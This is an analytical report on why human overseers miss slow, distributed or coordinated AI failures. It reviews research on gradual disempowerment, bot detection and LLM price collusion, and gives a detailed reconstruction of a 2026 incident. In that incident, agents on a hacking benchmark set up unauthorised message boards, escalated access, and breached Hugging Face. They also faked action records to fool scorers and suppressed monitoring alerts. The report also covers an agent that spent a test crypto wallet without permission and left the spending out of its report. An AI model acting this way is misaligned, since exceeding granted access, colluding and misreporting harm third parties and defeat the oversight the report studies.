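Leaked passwords accumulate too, because each one remains dangerous until somebody changes it. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that a coding assistant exposed live passwords after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. Earlier leaks like these remain a risk during a week without new ones, even though that week may look like an improvement.

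*OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. Anyone relying on that report would have missed the spending, but they could have found it by comparing the wallet's balance before and after. Checking a stock directly, such as a balance, is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent to report every flow.

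One good objection to worrying about accumulation is that companies already keep records of it. Cloud providers send bills, wallets have balances, and a computer can list every permission an agent holds. Unlike someone watching a color slowly change, a company can save January's list of permissions and compare it with December's in seconds. When people have such a list and still miss accumulation, it is mostly because they didn't check it.

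However, the number of permissions can be a poor measure of what agents can do. Permission to read one calendar counts the same as permission to control an entire database. A company that tried to reduce the count might issue fewer but broader permissions, which would improve its figures while increasing the danger. Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination, as with access to customer records and outside email. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n permissions, so when the total in the example rises from 100 to 132, the number of pairs rises 75%, from 4,950 to 8,646. Most pairs are harmless, and a pair matters only if one agent holds both permissions or several agents work together. But a reviewer who approves permissions one at a time never considers the pairs.

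### Many small delegations

Some writers fear that people and institutions across society will similarly hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a good reason, until humans have little control left. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI will make people much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, at the expense of more important goals that are hard to measure. For example, a hospital could use AI to shorten its waiting times while its doctors gradually lost the skills they would need to overrule it. Those skills are also a stock, but probably nobody would be measuring them, while the waiting times would appear in every monthly report.

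Christiano also described a more abrupt danger. Training may produce AI systems that try to expand their own influence, and these could gradually come to dominate the institutions that use them and then cause a sudden breakdown.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative AI catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, which is the usual picture, a superintelligent system causes the disaster in a single overwhelming event. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms that people usually regard as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold. This threshold makes early warning difficult. A bath that is 99% full looks much like one that is 90% full, and neither has damaged the floor, so someone who judges the risk by the damage so far will see no reason to turn off the tap.

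*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that existing trends and incentives might be enough to make humans lose their influence over the main systems of society, even without a hostile AI or a single transformative advance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one possible route, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid jobs until they can no longer afford basic necessities. People who lose their jobs this way could also lose political influence. A government that needs its citizens' labor and taxes has a strong reason to listen to them, and a weaker one if machines produce most of the country's wealth.

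One objection is that people will push back, because customers can leave companies whose AI treats them badly, workers can strike, and legislatures can restrict what AI may decide. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and criticizes such accounts for assuming, openly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption.

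Both replies give good reasons not to assume a present trend will continue indefinitely. In the permissions example, though, the company pushed back by revoking six permissions a week, and the total still rose for four weeks. Laws and lawsuits reduce AI's influence only if they take back more decisions than people hand over in the same period. A pause in AI progress would not necessarily stop people from delegating more decisions to existing systems.

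Resistance could also weaken as people delegate more to AI systems. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion employees who do most of the world's work. He said the change would by then be impossible to undo, because almost all of the "people" doing anything would not want it undone. A society that waited to see whether delegation was harmful might then be unable to reverse it.

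These are scenarios rather than measurements. A company can count an agent's permissions, but there is no agreed unit for human influence, and nobody keeps a record of how much of it remains. It is therefore hard to show whether human influence is falling.

### Unseen or tolerated

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if everyone notices it. Suppose 1,000 companies can each let AI take over their purchasing. Each company that does so gains $10,000 a year, but makes the market a little harder for people to correct when something goes wrong, which costs every company $20 a year. Whatever the others do, a company is $9,980 better off if it delegates. But if all 1,000 delegate, each gains $10,000 and loses $20,000.

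Every manager could know these figures and still make the same choice. A better chart of AI's growing role would not change their decisions, because they would already know about the growth. The companies would need a rule that applied to all of them, or a tax that made each one pay for the harm it does to the others. People may also accept AI's growing role because they like the results. If AI makes better purchasing decisions and the companies can still reverse them, there may be nothing wrong with delegating.

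With unseen accumulation, by contrast, the manager who saw grants fall from 20 to 4 may sincerely believe that the agents have less access than before, and might revoke dozens of permissions on learning that they have more. The two problems can also occur together, when people accept each small step because a shifting baseline has hidden how much the steps add up to.

An investigator can distinguish these cases by testing noticing and acting separately. A manager who guesses 90 permissions, learns that there are 130 and cuts them back had missed the problem, while one who correctly answers 130 and leaves them alone has tolerated it. Researchers could run a similar test on society using something countable, such as the share of loan applications that AI decides without human review. They could ask people to estimate the share, tell them the true figure, and then ask whether they want it to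 be lower. If most people already knew the figure and were happy with it, a detection bias would be a poor explanation for its growth. If they knew the figure and wanted it to be lower, they would be in the same position as the thousand companies.

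## Coordination spread over many actors

The thousand companies that handed their purchasing to AI never agreed on anything, and an investigator who examined one of them would find only a sensible business decision. Coordination spread across a company's own AI agents is similarly hard to detect, because it doesn't show up in any single agent's record.

Suppose two of the hundred agents each open a customer database on about half of all working days, as their jobs require, so neither log looks unusual. If they opened it on exactly the same days over a twenty-day period, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in a million. An overseer could read both logs carefully, one after the other, and miss the match because it appears only when the logs are compared.

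Comparing logs can produce false alarms. A hundred agents make 4,950 pairs, and over ten days about five of those pairs would match perfectly by chance. Even the twenty-day match could have occurred without coordination, since both agents might follow the same weekly schedule.

Agents can coordinate in several ways, and each leaves its evidence in a different place:

| How the agents affect one another | Example | Where the evidence is |
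|---|---|---|
| One operator directs them all | Social media bots that promote a politician | Matching behavior across accounts |
| They send messages | The unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 | The messages |
| They change something they all use | One agent leaves a password in a shared folder and another uses it | The history of the folder |
| They watch one another's public actions | Sellers that respond to one another's prices | Prices over time |

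The agents in the password example don't need a plan. One may save the password to make its own next task easier, and another may find it while looking for something else.

### The expectation of a leader

Even when people see a collective pattern, they often explain it wrongly. Each bird in a flock reacts to its neighbors, and the one in front just happens to be there, but most people assume it is leading. Resnick (1996), in *Beyond the Centralized Mindset*, studied this habit with about a dozen high-school students. Over eight to ten sessions, the students used software to write simple rules for thousands of simulated creatures.

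Two students simulated a one-lane road. Each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up to the speed limit. The students expected the cars to spread out evenly, but traffic jams formed. Other students who saw the program were just as surprised, and one said he hadn't expected a problem "since there was nothing there". Resnick concluded that people attribute patterns to a leader or a "seed", such as a broken bridge. The students were partly right about seeds, because no jam formed when they spaced the cars perfectly evenly, so the jams had grown from small random differences in spacing.

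Another pair of students wanted simulated ants to gather their dead into piles, and proposed a leader ant that would tell the others where to go. They were sure that a simpler method would fail because ants would keep taking bodies from existing piles. But a similar method worked with simulated termites. Each of 1,000 termites picked up any wood chip it bumped into and put it down when it bumped into another chip. After 20,000 steps, they had gathered about 2,000 scattered chips into 34 piles. No termite sent a message or had any information about the piles as a whole. Each responded to where the chips already lay, much as an AI agent might respond to a file that another agent left.

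Scientists can make the same mistake. In 1970 Evelyn Fox Keller and Lee Segel showed how slime-mold cells could cluster without special cells signaling them to do so. According to Resnick, other researchers kept assuming for another decade that such cells must exist.

Chi (2005), in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, offers an explanation that distinguishes direct processes from emergent ones. In a direct process, particular parts cause the pattern, as when the heart pumps blood around the body. In an emergent process, the pattern is the net result of all the parts doing the same kind of thing. When dye spreads through water, all the molecules bounce around at random rather than heading for the clear water, and more dye leaves the crowded area than enters it because more dye is there to leave. Students tend to explain such a process as a direct one with a purpose. One said that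 carbon dioxide leaves the blood in the lungs because it "wants to get out".

Such mistakes can survive teaching. After about two hours with a textbook passage, 71% of 24 eighth-graders understood blood's basic route through the body. After lessons on diffusion, only about 3 of 100 tenth-graders and 1 of 252 eighth-graders had what the researchers called a sound understanding. The blood and diffusion studies used different tests, so some of the gap may reflect a stricter standard for diffusion. Chi suggests that teaching students about emergent processes in general could help them in many subjects. Most of Resnick's students came to appreciate leaderless explanations, although they often struggled to apply them. However, he had no comparison group and was there throughout to question their assumptions.

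These studies measured how people explain a pattern, not whether they notice it, since everyone could see the traffic jam. An overseer with the same habit might notice that agents' behavior matches, look for a ringleader, find none, and wrongly conclude that the agents aren't coordinating.

### Groups that people can see at a glance

People can be very good at noticing collective patterns when the whole group is in view, an ability vision researchers call ensemble perception. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Haberman and David Whitney, people who briefly saw a set of faces could judge the average expression but were poor at saying which faces they had seen. People can also see that a cloud of dots is drifting left when only a minority of the dots move that way and the rest move at random.

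This ability has limits that matter for oversight. An average gives little information about a few unusual members, so someone who took in a hundred agents at a glance might still miss three that were working together. A display also has to show the feature the agents share. Dots showing how busy each agent is would not reveal that two of them always open the same database.

People also see coordination where there is none, as with the randomly moving darts in the wolfpack effect. Some conspiracy theories involve a similar mistake. Drivers who see every gas station in town raise prices on the same morning may suspect that the owners secretly agreed to do it, when the actual cause is that all the stations had to pay more for fuel.

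People are most likely to miss coordination when they see the members of a group one at a time. When the pattern is obvious but the leader isn't, they are more likely to notice the coordination and invent a leader.

### Judging bots one account at a time

The closest human test comes from social media. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues discovered almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts promoting a candidate for mayor of Rome (*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, 2017). Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers, and posted a few ordinary things a day, such as quotations. Whenever the candidate posted something, all of the accounts reposted it within minutes, though any one of them could have belonged to a keen supporter.

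Cresci and colleagues mixed newer bots like these with older, cruder ones and genuine users, then asked 247 people to judge the accounts one at a time. All 247 used Twitter and had passed a test that included recognizing older bots. At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided how it was classified.

| Type of account | Number judged | Judged to be bots |
|---|---|---|
| Older bots | 1,516 | 91% |
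| Newer bots | 1,393 | 24% |
| Genuine users | 1,377 | 8% |

This test included genuine accounts, so it allows an estimate of sensitivity (d′). For these majority decisions, d′ is about 2.8 for the older bots and 0.7 for the newer ones. It is practically zero for the Rome bots alone, because people flagged 8.0% of them and 7.9% of the genuine users.

Cresci and colleagues also tested software on the Rome bots and on a group of bots that advertised Amazon products. One program, BotOrNot?, used more than 1,000 features to assess each account separately. A method called digital DNA instead compared accounts with one another. It turned each account's history of actions into a string of characters, then searched for accounts whose strings shared a suspiciously long stretch. A third method linked accounts that used similar web addresses, hashtags, mentions and reposts.

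| Who or what judged | Rome bots caught | False alarms | Amazon bots caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, one account at a time | 8% | 8% | 51% | 8% |
| BotOrNot?, one account at a time | 21% | 8% | 95% | 2% |
| Links between similar accounts | 94% | 6% | 94% | 9% |
| Digital DNA | 97% | 2% | 86% | 0% |

*Social Fingerprinting* (2017), which describes the digital DNA approach, argues that nobody can notice a group's shared traits by considering its accounts one by one. The results for the Rome bots fit this well. But BotOrNot? caught more of the Amazon bots than digital DNA did, so members of a coordinated group can also be detected individually. Software that compares accounts also has to compare the right features. Another grouping method, which relied mostly on the words in the posts, was right only about half the time, probably because the newer bots posted much the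 same kind of text as everyone else.

The test has other limits. Cresci and colleagues identified the bots by comparing accounts with one another, so they may have overlooked bots that behaved differently from the rest of their group. That would make any method that looks for similarity seem more accurate than it is. The newer bots were also better disguised than the older ones, so people might have missed them even if each had worked alone. Most importantly, nobody showed the 247 people a group of accounts side by side. The researchers found the bots by comparing accounts this way, so people can find this kind of coordination when they have the records together and a reason to compare them.

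Kolomeets, Tushkanova and colleagues (*Experimental Evaluation*, 2024) avoided the problem with the labels by buying bots from dealers. They asked 62 students who had attended lectures on bot detection to judge accounts on the Russian network VKontakte. The students caught 84% of the cheapest bots but only 41% of those that dealers had made from real people's accounts, not counting answers of "I do not know".

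The students' performance also depended on which genuine accounts they saw. They wrongly flagged 61% of genuine accounts drawn from the whole network but only 7.5% of those belonging to people at one university, while the share of bots they caught hardly changed. Seeing many similar genuine users may have given them a better idea of what was normal. But many of the accounts from the wider network had empty profiles, which made them look like bots, and some may really have been bots.

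Methods that analyze groups of accounts can also make mistakes. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) notes that a small, loosely coordinated group of bots may leave too little evidence to find, while closely coordinated humans can look automated. The software detects similarity between accounts, but someone still has to work out the reason for it.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

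The clearest AI example of diffuse coordination is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studies it in a simulated market where two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. At the competitive price of about $1.47, each firm earns about $22 a round. If both charge $1.92, each earns about $34, which maximizes their combined profit.

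A firm that cuts its price to $1.60 while its rival stays at $1.92 earns about $41 that round, $7 more than if it had also stayed at $1.92. But if the cut sends both firms back to $1.47, the firm earns about $12 less in every later round than it would have at $1.92. A firm that expects retaliation therefore has a reason to keep its price high, even if it has never communicated with its rival.

Fish and colleagues let language models set the prices in 42 runs of 300 rounds each. Every agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest colluding or mention that the rival was also an AI. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

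Prices nevertheless ended up above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the emphasis on profit, the firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions instead mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The main experiment used GPT-4, and Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

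They then tested whether fear of price wars was part of the cause. They went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and found that the agent set a higher price. An overseer would have had trouble finding such sentences. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, about one in 370, mentioned a price war. Most of these were about avoiding one, which on its own sounds like ordinary business caution.

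*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of collusion is easy to disrupt. The researchers used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead each agent was instructed to plan, how much data it had, and the number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
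| Two agents, one with less data about its rival | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Firms in real markets have different goals, data and software, so the 22% figure probably overstates the danger in many of those markets. But some may be uniform enough for coordination to arise. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations in which pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. An investigator who studied stations that used an algorithm without checking whether their competitors did too could have missed the effect.

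The implications for a company with a hundred agents are unclear. The agents may all be copies of one model with similar instructions, which would make coordination easier. But collusion had almost disappeared with just five sellers. These market results may not apply to agents working for the same company, though, because they may have little reason to undercut one another.

Reading the agents' reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in a similar market and measured collusion as:

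(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With the profits in the earlier example, firms that averaged $28 a round would score 0.5. Lee and Park compared the causes each model mentioned in its reasoning with the causes that best explained its prices statistically. With three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behavior better than any other model's did, but its prices were still above the competitive level. An agent can honestly report that it is watching its rivals' prices and still help keep prices high.

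Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning is not enough by itself, but it may still help. The most collusive model accurately described its intention to cooperate, and a monitor looking for such statements could have raised an alert.

### Looking for a culprit

Each pricing agent could pursue its own firm's profit and respond to its rival's prices, and customers could end up paying more. The agents did not need to share a goal or know that they shared one, though people usually take "coordination" to mean both. Fish and colleagues point out that prices can rise this way even if every merchant acts in good faith. A cautious merchant might ask ChatGPT whether it would collude with other sellers. When Fish and colleagues tried this, the answer was no.

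The participants don't need to play the same role. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. For example, a platform might learn which position in a list the assistants favor, while sellers learn which descriptions persuade them. Shoppers lose out even though the platform and the sellers have made no agreement.

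Groups of agents can also cause harm without coordinating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates collusion from conflict and from miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to work together. The agents that released malware against one another while rewriting the same system were in conflict. An overseer who looked only for secret cooperation would misunderstand what had happened.

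The distinction affects what an overseer should do. The Rome bots had a single operator, so stopping that operator would have stopped them all. Replacing one of two patient pricing agents with another just like it would probably change nothing, since the new agent would face the same incentives. But giving one of them less data about its rival cut the price increase from 22% to 7%.

An overseer can test for a ringleader by rerunning the task without the suspected agent, much as Fish and colleagues reran their market with one plan changed. If the pattern disappears, that agent was probably important. If it persists, the cause may be something the agents share, such as their instructions or a common folder. But another agent might have taken over the removed agent's role, so the overseer would have to check whether any agent behaved differently in the rerun before ruling out a leader.

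People may be responsible even if no agent is a ringleader, because somebody chose the agents' instructions and decided what they could see. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who told companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

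## What was noticed and missed in the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. By then, the agents had been leaving one another messages on an unauthorized board, on and off, for two months. OpenAI has since published a timeline of what the agents did and what its staff saw, so outsiders can work out where detection failed and whether the failures fit the claim about oversight.

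The agents behind the break-in were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had not given them a way to talk to one another, but agents discovered that they could leave notes on Artifactory, an internal server from which they could download software packages. Tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved prompted much of the communication. They made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these notes.

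### From the first note to the outage

On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note on the Artifactory server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own. By May 26, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the notes.

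Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI hasn't said which team this was, whom the team told, or whether it thought what it saw was important. OpenAI also hasn't reported that anyone stopped a run as a result.

On June 27, a day after agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many network entry points to see which are open. On-call staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network, but advised that the run did not need to stop.

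Heavy activity continued for another week, until it crashed Artifactory late on July 4. An alert the next day brought in incident responders, who found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

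Rebuilding the server wiped the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect, but Axios' earlier *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) lists clearing the board among the repairs, as though OpenAI had meant to do it. If OpenAI's account is right, the leaders didn't know they had removed the board, so they had no reason to watch for another.

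OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, Axios reports, and restarted the evaluations on July 7. It had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents still tended to look for new ones and to recruit one another. The research model behind most of the later activity had trained while the first board was in use. Serious unauthorized communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs that shaped the model.

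### The second board

Agents started a new message board on July 8. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research reconstructed what happened on it. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

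An agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet on July 10 and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, about 54 hours after the board's first message, an agent obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems for the first time. Over 90% of the agents then active on the board soon joined in.

The attack had coordinators but no single leader. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, but other agents directed most of the work against Hugging Face. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12, probably because an outside process shut them down. Activity then fell, but because so many agents stopped at once, the drop doesn't show whether the coordinators had been essential.

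OpenAI has not reported that any of this triggered an alert at the time. It learned of the attack when Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later.

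On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realized from this conversation that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

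OpenAI was also somewhat lucky. An attack on its own systems set off the July 19 alert, and OpenAI says that attack played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover what they had done.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the detection. The company uses language models to separate real warnings from everyday noise in its security records. The correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion.

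Hugging Face then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines.

In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and July 13. The agents spent about two and a half days of that period inside its systems. They restored their access whenever defenders closed off a route, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, but most of the agents on the board had already stopped running, so its response probably wasn't the main reason the attack died down.

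The timeline attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent", although Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face could see a stream of related actions but not the board where the agents divided up the work, though it did not need to know how many there were to lock them out.

Hugging Face's success fits the evidence from social media bots, many of which people could catch only by comparing accounts. But Hugging Face had an easier job than OpenAI, because any activity by the agents in its internal systems was unauthorized, whereas OpenAI had put them on its own network and told them to practice hacking. Hugging Face doesn't say how many false alarms its system raises, or how long the signals had been there before the system connected them.

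### Where detection failed

OpenAI sometimes failed to notice the agents' activity, and sometimes noticed it but failed to recognize its significance or to act.

| Date | Event | Noticed? | Significance recognized? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–25 | Agents leave the first notes | No reported sighting | No | None |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board | Yes | Unknown | None reported |
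| June 27 | An alert leads on-call staff to the board | Yes | Apparently not | Staff let the run continue |
| July 4–6 | Artifactory crashes | Yes | The break-in, but not the communication | OpenAI shuts down and rebuilds the server |
| July 8–13 | Agents start a second board and breach Hugging Face | Not by OpenAI | No | None by OpenAI |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | Yes | Yes, but not whose agents they were | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
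| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents | Yes | Yes, within about a day | OpenAI stops the evaluations |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That fairly describes July 8 to July 18, but it doesn't explain June 27, when a tool raised an alert and the people who investigated it found the board. Better detection would not have helped unless they had also drawn a different conclusion from what they found.

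The entry for June 27 is partly a guess. The staff may not have seen why the board mattered, or they may have worried about it but thought they lacked the authority to halt an expensive run. OpenAI's statement that the significance was "not apparent" to leaders on July 5 also does not make clear whether anyone had told them what the on-call staff had found eight days earlier.

### How well the incident fits the claim

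The best evidence for the claim is the contrast between June 27 and July 5. In June, staff knew about the board and let the run continue. In July, a crash led the company to shut down the server within a day, even though its leaders didn't know about the board. Nearly eight weeks of communication between agents had not led to a similar response.

Sudden events may attract more attention, as the claim holds, but staff would have to repair a crashed server anyway. The July responders also had better evidence of danger, because they found the administrator-level break-in. The agents had gained that access the day before the June alert, but OpenAI does not say that the June staff had found the break-in.

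The incident does not fit well with the other half of the claim, that people are quick to notice things that act like agents. A note asking strangers for help is a very clear sign of agency, yet the sightings of the board prompted no known response, while a failed server did. If people have a strong tendency to react to signs of agency, it was not enough to make them act here.

Slow change may help explain what people missed in May and June, but checking this would require figures on how fast the first board grew, which OpenAI hasn't published. Slow change is a poor explanation for the second board, which had more than a thousand messages within three hours.

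Exponential growth bias doesn't explain the second board either. Agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours but only 765 in the next three, so growth was already slowing. A straight-line forecast from the first three hours would have predicted about 48,000 messages by the end of July 13, reasonably close to the 63,000 or so that Wijk and colleagues identified, not counting files. That forecast would have justified stopping the run. Some of the growth also came from OpenAI launching more agents on July 10 and 11, rather than from self-propagation.

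The idea that people miss coordination when they look at agents one at a time is better supported. No single agent's transcript showed the whole project. Even the agent that started the main board apparently believed the others had discovered messaging independently. But the board was a shared record of the coordination, so an overseer who knew where to look didn't have to piece it together from hundreds of transcripts.

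Finding the messages would still have been difficult. The relevant part of the server contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on July 20, so only about one entry in 300 was an identified message. But most of the other entries also seemed related to cheating, so even a small random sample might have shown that something was wrong.

Understanding the messages was even harder. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days investigating at OpenAI, used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. The agents made errors that took the investigators some time to catch. Any human overseer would have struggled with this much text, even without an evolved bias.

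### Explanations that do not need a bias

The people who saw the early signs apparently worked in different parts of the company. One team saw board activity in May, on-call staff investigated an alert in June, and a group of leaders handled the crash in July. Each may have acted sensibly given what they knew, but nobody connected the three events. OpenAI says this kind of behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. For example, a security team looks for intruders and may not know what to do about agents that the company itself put on the network.

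Context also made the June alert look less serious. A port sweep from an accountant's computer would be alarming, but ExploitGym is a hacking test, where hacking tools are normal. Staff who see a lot of harmless hacking have good reason to require more evidence before they stop a run. In signal detection terms, they would have a high criterion, and their sensitivity would also be lower because permitted and forbidden hacking look similar.

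Stopping a run may also have been difficult. Since the incident, OpenAI has been developing tools to identify and halt evaluations across the company, and setting clearer rules about who may stop a run or approve restarting it. If it lacked these in June, the person on call had to make an awkward decision with little support.

Weekend staffing may have played a part. June 27 was a Saturday, July 5 was a Sunday, and the breach began on a Friday evening, San Francisco time. OpenAI hasn't said that staffing mattered. But the attackers spread through Hugging Face's systems over that weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

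Hindsight makes all of these failures look more obvious than they were. Anyone who knows the outcome can identify the May 12 note as the beginning, but on that day it was one file on a busy server. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says that they "should have".

California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state may be right that a company testing powerful hacking agents with reduced safeguards should expect one to escape eventually. The separate question for detection bias is whether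 the person on call could have known on June 27 that this run would lead to an attack.

Judging the June decision fairly requires knowing how often similar warnings were followed by no harm. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If one in 80 such cases led to an attack on another company, someone who always let the run continue would be right 79 times out of 80. By the smoke detector principle, though, stopping would still be the better policy if an attack were more than 80 times as bad as a needless interruption. An attack may well be that bad, since OpenAI later paused some of its training and now faces a lawsuit.

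A single incident can't establish a detection bias. That would require comparing many incidents, some sudden and some gradual, to see whether staff responded more slowly to gradual ones that were just as dangerous. The 80 or more alleged cases might allow such a comparison, but California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about them.

Most of the public information about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or how it handled the incident, and almost all their evidence covered July 7 to 13. They can therefore confirm what the agents did that week, but not who at OpenAI saw the earlier warnings or what those people thought.

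### Whether newer monitoring would have caught it

Before the incident, OpenAI had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says the system it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If the breach began at 04:38 UTC on July 11, the page would have arrived within about 30 hours of the main board's first message, and at least five hours before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials.

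OpenAI made this prediction retrospectively, by running monitors on old records. It is plausible because many of the agents wrote plainly in their reasoning that they were cheating or attacking another company. The agents tried to fool the automated scorer by faking parts of their action records, with some success in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but they showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning.

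The prediction is much weaker evidence than a successful detection would be. If the deployed system includes the improvements that OpenAI made to its monitors with hindsight, testing it on the same incident is like giving students an exam after showing them the questions. They should do well, but we would learn little about how they would do on a different exam.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for this test. Suppose 30,000 harmless agents were running and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand. Staff would receive 30 false alarms from a single experiment and, at half an hour each, would spend 15 hours ruling them out.

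Future agents might also interfere with the monitoring. According to the lawsuit that Boone describes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A test on the July records can't show how well a monitor would work against agents that interfere with it.

Even a correct alert helps only if somebody acts on it. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, far more warning than OpenAI now promises. A day's warning would have been enough if staff had responded as they did on July 19, when they began stopping runs within six hours, but useless if they had responded as on June 27. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so if it had counted among the most severe, this rule would have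 required staff to pause the run.

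## Whether these biases make oversight underweight some AI failures

The 2026 incident could not show whether OpenAI's staff would have reacted faster to a sudden danger than to an equally serious gradual one. The claim that overseers in general would do so rests on an argument with four premises:

1. People detect abrupt, agent-like events better than events that are slow, spread over many actors or growing by self-copying.
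2. This difference persists in overseers who are trained and motivated.
3. Oversight depends on unaided human noticing at some stage.
4. Some dangerous AI behavior is slow, spread out or self-copying.

Therefore overseers will catch less of that behavior than of equally harmful behavior of other kinds, or will catch it later.

### Whether people detect abrupt events better

The best evidence is for people missing slow changes, because Frey's participants noticed quick color changes far more often than slow ones. There is fair evidence that people miss harm spread over many actors. People who judged Twitter accounts one at a time missed most of the newer, coordinated bots, though these were also better disguised than the older ones. The experiments on exponential growth mostly measured forecasting rather than noticing. An overseer who knows that 32 copies are running has noticed them, even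 if the overseer misjudges how many there will be later.

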